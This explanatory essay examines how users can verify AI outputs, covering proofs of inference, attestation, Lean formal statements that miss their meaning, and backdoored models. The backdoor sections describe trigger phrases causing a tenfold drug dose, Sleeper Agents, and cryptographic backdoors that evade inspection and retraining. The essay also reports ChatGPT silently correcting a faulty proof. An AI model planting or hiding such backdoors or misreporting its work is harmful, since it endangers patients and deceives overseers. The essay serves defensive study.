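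Attestable reportedly proves a single request about three times as fast as FlashProve, which proves 17 tokens a second without batching. But outsiders cannot rerun Attestable's tests, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes. Anyone with the right hardware can rerun FlashProve's tests, because Anthropic published the code.

In these systems, generating a proof usually takes much more computation than running the model. Xia and colleagues give several reasons. AI chips are designed to multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while proofs use whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime and often need much longer numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, which ordinary inference can discard as soon as the next layer has used it. It then has to commit to much of this data, and may have to move it in and out of the GPU's memory because it does not all fit.

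Some of these computing requirements may fall. FlashProve already keeps the weights in the host computer's memory and loads them in segments, so it needs only one GPU for a model whose compressed weights take up 232 GB. Hardware designers have so far done little to reduce the computing that proofs of this kind require. Xia and colleagues found that only three of the twenty specialised hardware designs they reviewed had been tried on any machine-learning model, and none on a language model.

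### Running the model again

Many users do not need a proof of every reply, and other methods take much less computation. The most direct is to run the model again on the same prompt and compare the results. Repeating every reply roughly doubles the computation, while repeating a random 1% adds about 1%. A checker who repeats 1% of replies has a better than 99% chance of catching a provider that swapped the model on 500 replies, but only a 1% chance of catching a single swap.

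Running the model again requires the weights. If they are secret, the user has to trust an auditor who has a copy, and the developer has to trust the same auditor not to leak it.

The comparison is also complicated because the same prompt can produce different replies, even when a model always picks its highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes this problem. Adding the same floating-point numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The checker must either tolerate small differences, which gives a dishonest provider some room to cheat, or require the provider to use software that always calculates in the same order.

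If several providers run the same model, a user can ask more than one and call in a referee when their answers differ. Each provider commits to its intermediate results, and the referee finds the first step where they differ by repeatedly halving the range it has to search. This takes about 30 comparisons for a run of a billion steps. The referee then recalculates only that step. The user pays for at least two runs and has to trust the referee and trust that at least one provider is honest.

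### Checking a sample of the work

Anchuri and colleagues apply random checking within a single run. The provider commits to a record of all its intermediate results before learning which ones the verifier will examine. The verifier picks random paths through the network, and the provider opens the commitment only along those paths. In tests on the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B, this greatly reduced proving times, which had previously been minutes long.

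Sampling works well against a crude model swap. If 1% of the entries in a record are wrong, 300 independent random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling works less well against a small, targeted change, such as one false step just before the model picks a token. The user does not have to trust a new party, but must accept a larger chance of error than with a full proof. Opened entries may also disclose some of the provider's data unless the scheme takes extra steps to hide it.

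Another method takes a compact fingerprint of the activations, which are the numbers that pass between a model's layers. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint that tolerates the small numerical differences between types of GPU. In the paper's tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. The evidence is statistical, however, and these tests do not rule out that a provider could deliberately imitate the fingerprint. Whoever checks the fingerprint also needs the model's weights to recompute the activations.

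Random checking could make full proofs more practical too. Because FlashProve produces its proofs after the replies, a user could collect 1,000 replies and then demand proofs for ten of them at random. The average proving work per reply would fall from about 72 times the work of reading the prompt to less than the work of reading it once. If the provider had swapped the model on 30% of the replies, all ten chosen replies would be genuine only about 3% of the time. The provider would have to commit to its records in advance and face a penalty for failing to produce a proof, because it could otherwise blame a technical fault whenever the user picked a swapped reply.

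### Relying on the chip maker

Another method is hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about which software it is running. The maker builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software being loaded and signs the hash with this key. Anyone with the maker's public key can check the signature. The user then compares the hash with that of the software the provider promised to run. If that software loads only weights with a particular hash, the attestation also identifies the model.

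Attestation lets the model run at close to its normal speed, in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and with its full context. Companies were therefore already using it while proofs of inference were still prototypes. Google described such a system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. According to noze, a machine in this system receives the credentials it needs only if its attestation matches Google's "internal reference values". Anthropic published a scheme with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025.

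The user instead has to trust the chip maker to have designed the chip properly and protected its keys, and the developers of the attested software to have left no way to bypass it. Someone also has to decide which hashes are acceptable, and Google does this in its own system.

Since 2025, researchers have reported several attacks in which someone with physical access to a machine defeats its attestation. noze notes that the H100's stated protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. The party with physical access is often the hosting company, whose honesty the user wants to check. Attestation is more useful for checking a reseller that rents machines in someone else's data centre, because the reseller cannot open them without the owner's help.

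## Whether the proved statement says what people think it says

A proof of inference shows that certain weights, run on a certain prompt, give a certain reply. But the researcher with the medical questions wants to know whether Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them. Premise 2 of the replacement argument is that people can write the claims that matter about an AI system as formal statements. Even if they can, a user still has to know that the proved statement is the right one.

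Machine-checked mathematics is the easiest test for this premise because claims about AI systems are rarely as clear as theorems. Mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem means before anyone writes it in Lean, so they can recognise a mismatch in the Lean version as a plain mistake.

### Why no proof can certify the match

Suppose a programmer wants to verify a program that sorts lists, and specifies that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the programmer adds that the output must contain the same items as the input. But someone who sorts customers by surname may also expect two customers named Smith to stay in their previous order, which the longer specification still does not require.

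A proof assistant can verify that the second specification implies the first, because both are formal, but not that either one matches what the customer had in mind, which exists only as an intention or a few words of English. Writing the intention down formally would produce a third specification, open to the same doubt. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen point out in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that translating the formal text back into English does not help, because someone would then have to establish that the translation was faithful.

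*Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean's manual, the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean can settle only the first question. People can gather good evidence about the second by reading the statement and trying it on examples, but that evidence is not a proof.

### Statements that miss their target

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean version that looks right: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, and the mistake would cause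 a failure only if someone tried to prove it.

An error can also make a statement too easy to prove. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of lecture notes, uses the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. A translator who reversed the inequality would get "every prime less than 2 is odd". No prime is less than 2, so the statement is vacuously true, meaning it has no exceptions, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

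Both kinds of mistake occur in the problem sets that AI developers use to measure how well their systems prove theorems. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five such sets. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and, in 398 cases, produced machine-checked evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Many of the versions overlap and some warnings are false alarms, so these counts are not error rates.

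Lean's conventions cause some of the faults. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below 0, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by 0 also gives 0. In one problem, the formal version described *N* as the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no number below *N* be a period. Those numbers include 0, and every sequence repeats after a shift of 0. No sequence could meet the requirement, so any conclusion could be proved from it.

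Sometimes a formal statement is good but is not the one readers care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for instance, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, only that it went with the papers. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished.

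In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof for one such space, which is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI also asserts in the papers that infinitely many exist, but the Lean theorem does not cover that.

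### Checking a theorem and checking a paper

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. It published a long paper in ordinary mathematical prose and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two.

The term autoformalisation, meaning the use of AI to translate mathematics into a formal language, is used for two different tasks. In the first, the theorem is already stated in Lean, and the AI system may use the prose proof as a guide but succeeds if it finds any proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the system must translate the definitions, intermediate results and arguments without changing their meaning.

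A Lean proof that compiles is weak evidence that the prose argument behind it is sound. The team asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative when *x* is 0. The correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). ChatGPT corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. Someone who heard only that the proof compiled could conclude that the original argument was sound.

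The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version differ in a similar way. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of one function using four extra derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs five extra derivatives, so it is weaker. In a later step that estimates an effect of pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

These discrepancies between the prose and the formal proof do not cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that the prose proof is wrong. The Lean proof uses the weaker lemma, so the theorem does not need the stronger one. Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up needs to examine just one formal statement. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the stronger lemma, or to understand why the blow-up happens, must rely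 on text that Lean has not checked.

A dispute about another of OpenAI's results depends on what a formal statement means. theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts about mathematics under that name, quotes an abstract in which Nielsen calls OpenAI's disproof of Connes' rigidity conjecture invalid. Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and wrote Lean proofs of two obstacles to it. But Lean cannot accept two contradictory theorems unless its kernel or its logic is flawed. If Lean accepts both sets of code, Nielsen can be right only if OpenAI's formal statement does not mean that the conjecture is false. If it does mean that, Nielsen's own statements do not mean what Nielsen thinks they mean.

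### A limit on automatic translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument starts with a textbook that lists polynomials in *n* and several unknowns, with whole-number coefficients. The textbook's author picks one and defines *N* as the smallest *n* for which no natural-number values of the unknowns make the polynomial equal 0. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

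The algebra is trivial, but *N* may not exist. For every *n*, the polynomial *x* + *y* − *n* equals 0 when *x* = *n* and *y* = 0, so no smallest *n* without a solution exists, and *r* is undefined. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. But a common Lean function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes *N* equal to 0 and *r* equal to 1 without warning, and Lean accepts it.

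The translator must determine whether *N* exists to know when to refuse. Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can do this for every polynomial with nine or more unknowns. For any computer program, mathematicians can construct a polynomial that has a solution for a given *n* exactly when the program stops on input *n*. Some *n* therefore leaves the polynomial without a solution exactly when some input makes the program run forever.

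That question is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a program stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always solve this problem, but a program can make guesses that eventually become right. It runs the other program for longer and longer, guessing "never stops" until the other program stops. Nobody can tell in general when the guess has become final. Bastounis and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by how many of these guessing processes, called limits, it needs, one inside another. The halting problem needs one, the textbook example needs two, and more complicated definitions of *N* can require any number. The researchers therefore call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem that needs only a finite number of limits.

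The theorem applies to a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists. It does not rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know." Such a translator could use a different Lean function, which requires a proof that *N* exists before it returns anything. The translator might search for that proof forever, but it would not turn a meaningless remark into a theorem. Human translators cannot settle every such case either, and mathematicians usually show that the objects they define exist. The examples of AI systems changing an argument or a definition to satisfy Lean matter more than the theorem for judging real translations.

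### How wrong statements come to light

Reading a formal statement is usually far easier than reading its proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Buzzard's faulty version of the theorem is two lines long, and he expects any mathematician who knows Lean to spot the problem.

Using a definition also tests it, in a way. Many Lean statements build on Mathlib, a shared library that human experts check. If Mathlib defined prime numbers wrongly, someone would soon fail to prove a standard fact about primes or manage to prove an absurd one. People who write new definitions can run such tests deliberately. Ammanamanchi and colleagues compare their automatic checks to unit tests, which are small tests that programmers run on individual parts of a program.

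Many wrong statements also turn out to be unprovable. This is the main reason to believe a statement that the company Axiom recently proved in Lean, the classification of finite simple groups. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. By the theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

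The file with Axiom's statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Buzzard wrote on Xena in November 2026 that he had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If Axiom's system had defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false and could have no valid proof.

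### Where these safeguards weaken

A proof is evidence only against errors that would have made the statement false. If one of Axiom's definitions were too broad and let extra groups onto the list, every finite simple group would still be on it, and the theorem would be easier to prove. If the list included all groups, the theorem would be trivial. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a translator who is supposed to write that there are infinitely many odd numbers but writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements are true and Lean accepts proofs of both, so a proof would not expose the mistake.

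A statement without a proof lacks even this evidence. Google DeepMind keeps a public collection of conjectures written in Lean. A proposed addition states the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib does not yet define all the concepts it needs. If an AI system proved that formal statement, Lean would accept the proof whether it settled the conjecture or exploited a mistake in the added code that made the statement easier to prove, and mathematicians would have to work out which had happened.

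Someone also has to read the formal statements. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 formal declarations, and had mostly used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote people who then examined the translations. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of one book's target statements, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib. Human readers caught these errors quickly, which supports the view that statements are easier to check than proofs. But they were experts examining a prominent announcement, and most formal statements attract much less attention.

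Even careful researchers don't always check by hand that a formal statement means what was intended. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) used automatic checks on every problem but manual checks of meaning only in selected cases where mistranslation seemed more likely.

A statement about software can depend on even more text, because a program's meaning depends on the definition of its programming language. Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, notes that describing some languages takes tens of thousands of pages. He recommends simpler languages that need only a few pages, so that anyone interested can compare the formal definitions with what they know.

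### How much trust passes to the specification writer

How much a user has to trust the specification writer depends largely on how much of the statement the user can read. A mathematician who knows Lean can check a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem without trusting its writer, though they still depend on Mathlib's definitions of numbers and powers, which many others have read and used. For the classification of finite simple groups, almost everyone has to trust that 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions are right, with the existence of a proof as partial reassurance. Premise 2 may well be true in both cases, since a faithful formal statement plausibly exists, but it is much harder to know whether the classification's formal statement is faithful.

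A proof about a chatbot's reply also contains definitions that most users will never read. Someone has to specify what running the model means, including how it rounds numbers and chooses each token. An accepted proof from FlashProve's main test covers only the first token of the reply. A user who thought it covered the whole reply would be wrong, even if the verifier worked perfectly and Anthropic had described the system honestly.

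Trusting a specification writer is easier to justify in one respect than trusting a reseller. A reseller can secretly cheat on any reply, but a published specification stays the same until someone openly changes it, so one competent reader who finds a mistake can warn every user. Until then, every proof that relies on the specification has the same flaw, which can result from an honest oversight.

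## Why a correct run does not show a safe model

Suppose a specification has no mistakes, defines every rounding step and covers every token, and the researcher with the medical questions understands it. An accepted proof then shows which weights produced the reply from which prompt, but the reply can still be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash service got about one in six of the medical questions wrong, and every one of those answers could have had a valid proof.

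The same gap exists for information that an AI system looks up. Allen and colleagues describe tools called oracles, which can show that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. The site's reputation may be good evidence that the report is correct, but then the user is trusting the site.

Provenance is some evidence of quality if someone has tested the model. A reply from a model that did well on medical questions deserves more confidence than one from a model that did badly. But this holds only if the model does about as well on the user's question as on the test questions, and a dishonest developer can choose test questions on which it does better.

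### A model with a hidden trigger

Imagine a model that advises hospitals on drug doses. Someone has trained it to recommend ten times the right dose whenever a prompt contains the phrase "before the harvest moon", and to answer normally otherwise. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights. An attacker then gets the phrase into a patient's notes, a nurse pastes the notes into a prompt, and the model recommends a dangerous dose. The hospital's verifier correctly accepts the proof, because the committed weights do produce that reply to that prompt.

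Ordinary testing would probably miss the trigger. If one prompt in ten million contains the phrase, an evaluator who tries 100,000 typical prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing the bad advice. Evan Hubinger and colleagues built similar models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), training them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior.

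The proof still has some value to the hospital. If the developer replaces the weights after the accident and claims that the model never gave such advice, anyone can refute the claim by checking the saved prompt, reply and proof against the old commitment. This helps establish who was responsible, but only after the harm is done.

Premise 2 of the replacement argument requires people to write claims about a model as formal statements, which is harder for some claims than for others. "These weights gave this reply" is easy enough to formalise. "This model never recommends a dangerous dose" would require a formal account of which doses are dangerous for which patients. "This model is honest" is harder still, because someone would have to define, in terms of billions of numbers, what it means for a model to believe one thing and say another.

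### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that for some models, an evaluator cannot feasibly find a trigger even by examining the weights. The result uses mathematics similar to that behind zero-knowledge proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser co-invented.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier to sort loan applications into "approve" and "reject". The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on past applications that the firm has never seen. But the firm has planted a backdoor, and with a secret key it can reverse the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly. The firm could then sell customers advice on which digits of the loan amount to change.

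The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the firm's classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time does not grow explosively with the size of the model. The strength of the result depends on what the bank can examine.

If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, the firm can plant an undetectable backdoor in any model. The firm adds a component that treats the least significant digits of an application as a digital signature on the rest, and changes the decision if the signature is valid. The firm can sign any application, but the bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some of the firm's doctored applications would not help the bank make a new one. This construction assumes only that secure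 digital signatures exist, an assumption that most online commerce also relies on.

A bank that could read the weights might notice the component that checks signatures. For two simpler kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors that remain undetectable even then. One kind uses random Fourier features. The training program draws many random waves, measures where each input falls on every wave, and learns how to combine the measurements. The firm follows this program exactly and uses the right data, but it draws the waves from a distribution with a secret direction. A small step in that direction moves an input about half a cycle along nearly every wave, so peaks become troughs and the decision flips. For anyone who does not know the direction, telling these waves from ordinary random ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for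 any realistic computer.

The theorem also limits what certification can achieve. An inspector who works quickly from the finished model and never passes a backdoored one must also fail almost all honestly trained models of this kind. Otherwise the inspector's method would tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out.

Large language models do not use random Fourier features, and nobody has proved that one can hide a backdoor of this stronger kind. The signature construction, however, does apply to them in principle. In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic components to build backdoors inside transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. They designed them so that a defender with the full weights could not find an input that triggers them. A clean inspection report therefore cannot rule out a backdoor planted by a careful attacker. Inspection may still catch a careless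 attacker, and these results do not show that backdoors are common.

### Why a proof of training is not enough

If nobody can find the backdoor in the finished model, the bank could ask the firm to prove that it trained the model correctly. Such proofs are possible in theory, though they take considerably more computation than the training itself. The firm with the secret direction would pass a simple version of this check, because it ran the right program on the right data and tampered only with the random numbers.

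Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies: the bank could supply the random numbers, the firm could prove that it drew them properly, or a group of servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. These remedies work only if the bank already knows which training program it wants. If the bank hires the firm for its expertise, the firm designs the program, and a proof that the firm ran it faithfully does not show that the program is harmless. Users of commercial chatbots are in the same position, since the developers design the training.

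### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank could try to disable any backdoor without looking for it. It could train the model a little more on clean data, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature backdoor can survive this. It could also add random noise to several copies of each application and take the most common decision, so that the noise masks a tiny doctored change. To do this, the bank has to know roughly how large the doctored changes are. A firm that expects the noise can design a backdoor that needs changes so large that the noise required to mask them would also make the classifier useless on honest applications.

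In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan found cases where removal provably works. A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose the right answer to any question *x* is some fixed multiple of *x*, modulo 101. The user knows this but does not know the multiple, which is 7. The model always answers correctly except on its trigger, *x* = 50, where it answers 0 instead of 47. A user who wants the answer for 50 does the following:

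1. Pick a random number, say 20.
2. Ask the model about 50 + 20 = 70. It answers 86.
3. Ask the model about 20. It answers 39.
4. Subtract: 86 − 39 = 47, which is right.

The user never asked the trigger question and never learned that it existed. The method fails for only two of the 101 possible random numbers, 0 and 50, so repeating it and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

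The guarantee depends on a known pattern in the true answers, not on how the attacker built the model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of it for several patterns, including answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Medical advice has no known pattern of this kind, because the right dose for one patient is not a simple combination of the right doses for two other patients chosen at random. For most of what people ask chatbots, users have no proven way to remove a backdoor that the model may have.

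### Proving that a system is safe

A more ambitious proposal is to prove safety itself. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue for AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee about their effects. An AI system that controls a diabetic patient's insulin pump can illustrate the three parts they call for:

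- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. For the pump, it would be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example that blood sugar never falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre.
- A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that its chance of failing to is below some bound.

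This design does not require anyone to understand the neural network. Dalrymple's research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency, planned a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's proposed actions and allow only those that satisfy the specification. The gatekeeper would also defend against backdoors, since it would block a dangerous dose regardless of which phrase had triggered it.

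Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that formal verification cannot deliver what its supporters hope. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe that world correctly. The threats that worry people most involve things nobody can model in enough detail, such as the effects of an unfamiliar virus on the human body. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which are often impossible to get. Dickson also doubts that AI will make formal verification much easier before dangerous systems arrive.

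The insulin pump shows why the main objection is serious. If its equations leave out alcohol, which can lower blood sugar, a patient who has been drinking may be in danger even though the proof is valid. Supporters reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models by leaving a margin for error. The equations could allow for any drop in blood sugar, whatever its cause, up to the largest that doctors consider possible. But a pump that must be safe in that worst case may give too little insulin to treat the disease, so someone has to decide how large the margin should be.

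Supporters can also say that a proof at least exposes its assumptions to criticism. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) takes this view of formal methods in general. It lists what a proof depends on, including a property, a model, assumptions and a match between the formal description and the deployed system, and treats these limits as what gives the evidence its meaning. A doctor can read the pump's equations and object that they omit alcohol, but nobody can read a neural network's weights that way.

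This reply seems right for systems with a narrow job, such as a pump. It helps little with a general-purpose chatbot, whose effects depend on the decisions of millions of people. A world model would have to predict what those people do with the chatbot's advice, and a specification would have to define harm for all of them.

AI has since become more helpful than Dickson expected, at least for writing proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had a Claude model formalise a software kit in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, welcome this but say that such a run does not yet answer the question "is this code correct?" They think the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions, which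 is where Dickson expected the difficulty to lie. By late 2026 the work closest to the three-part design was in software, where the "world" is a processor and its operating system, both of which engineers can describe precisely.

### When it does not matter who did the work

The argument for replacing trust with verification is strongest when the user can check the output itself. A mathematician who checks a proof in Lean does not need to know whether a colleague, a stranger or a backdoored model wrote it. In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude had written largely on its own in 11 days, using 29,500 intermediate theorems. Readers can accept the result without trusting Claude if they accept that the two-line Lean statement expresses the theorem correctly and that Lean's kernel is sound.

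Kleppmann (2025) makes the same case for software in *Prediction*. He would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one, because a checker rejects invalid proofs no matter who wrote them.

A large test of this idea came in October 2026, when Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Libraries are code that other programs use, for instance to read image files. The project started from fuzz tests, which look for bugs by feeding a program many random or malformed inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software. Claude's task was to prove that the result held for every possible input, since a fuzz test tries only some of them.

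EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, about two per library, where a fuzz test feeds data into the library. For each one, the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check a programmer wrote into the code). There are more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such inputs, so no amount of testing could cover them all.

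Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and the work took a few weeks. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the proofs at a billion lines. No one could read that much, but no one has to because Rocq's kernel checked it. Experts had earlier spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, although they proved much more about it than the absence of crashes.

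Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Claude patched some of them before completing the proofs, so the proofs' guarantee does not cover users who still run the unpatched versions.

The guarantee also holds only for single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, in a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V processors. Most laptops and servers use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are much more common than RISC-V but harder to model. Both projects examine the compiled program instead of its source code, so a compiler bug cannot undermine the proof.

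A more important limitation is that code that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. An image library that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy the property, and so would a program that copied the user's passwords to a stranger and then exited normally. A user who knows only that the code cannot crash therefore still has reason to care who wrote it, and a backdoored model could put a trigger in code that passes all of these proofs.

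A richer specification leaves less room for this. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal. For example, an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read past messages, and a conversation can become secure again after a theft. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. What the proof means depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of the processor. A sceptical reader has to examine those lines, which are 0.4% as long as the proof but still about as long as two or three novels.

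An AI agent helped write those specifications with human guidance, and the system accepted a proof only if it matched the approved version. Human approval matters because if a model writes the code, the proof and the specification, and nobody else reads the specification, the model's honesty and competence matter as much as they would without the proof. A backdoored model cannot get a false theorem past a sound kernel, but it can choose to prove a true theorem that doesn't establish what users need to know about the code.

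### Which uses of AI have checkable outputs

Keles compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, with a job that engineers can define exactly. A user interface is like the seat, for which there are guidelines and preferences but no formula. Common uses of AI vary in much the same way:

| Use | What a check can establish | What the user still has to trust or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | That the formal statement is true | That it says what the user meant |
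| Writing code with a specification | That the code has the specified properties | Everything the specification omits |
| Making a staff timetable | That nobody works two shifts at once and every shift is covered | Whether it is fair, and often whether a better one exists |
| Finding quotations in a document | That the words appear there | That the model left out nothing important |
| Translating or summarising | Names, dates and figures | Meaning, emphasis and tone |
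| Forecasting | The outcome, once it is too late to act on it | The forecast at the time it matters |
| Giving medical or legal advice | Arithmetic and cited sources | Whether the advice suits the person |
| Designing a page or writing a story | Simple rules, such as a word limit | Whether it is any good |

In the first few rows, a proof of inference adds little, because a user who has a checked timetable has no reason to care which model made it. Provenance matters more in the later rows, where the user has to rely on the model's track record, which is only useful if that model produced the answer. A hidden trigger also does the most damage in those rows. Proofs of inference are therefore most useful for the questions where they provide the least evidence that the answer is right.

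Users can sometimes turn a question whose answer is hard to check into one that is easier to check. For example, a nurse who needs a dose can ask a model for the calculation rather than just the number, including the patient's weight, the dose per kilogram and the page of the drug manual it came from. The nurse can then redo the calculation and look up the page in a minute or two, which would reveal a tenfold error whichever model had made it. A doctor would still need to decide whether the patient should have the drug at all.

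## What the developer does outside the proof

When users cannot check a model's answers themselves, they rely on the model's track record, which depends partly on what the company does when nobody has asked for a proof.

Suppose outside evaluators test the hospital's drug-dose model, and the developer proves that it ran the committed weights in every test. The proofs cover only those runs. The developer could still serve a cheaper model to clinics that never ask for proofs, or internally use a more capable one that no outsider has tested. If it later releases a new version, the hospital will see that the commitment has changed but not whether the advice has got worse.

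Even establishing which model evaluators tested can be difficult. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that used attestation in an evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Outsiders could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

### Why "nothing else" is harder to prove

A developer needs the record of one run to prove that it ran a test, but proving that it ran nothing else requires accounting for everything its computers could have done instead.

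The difference can matter for a single test result. Suppose a model's replies vary at random and it passes a safety test 10% of the time. A developer that runs the test 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one pass, and it can publish a valid proof of that run alone. Evaluators can prevent this by having the developer commit to the model and then supplying the random numbers themselves, so that repeating the test gives the same result. But they can't set conditions like these for everything else the company does.

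Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the full task into four questions. They ask them only about large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for months:

1. Did the developer do the work it declared?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do any other work?
4. Are there data centres that nobody declared?

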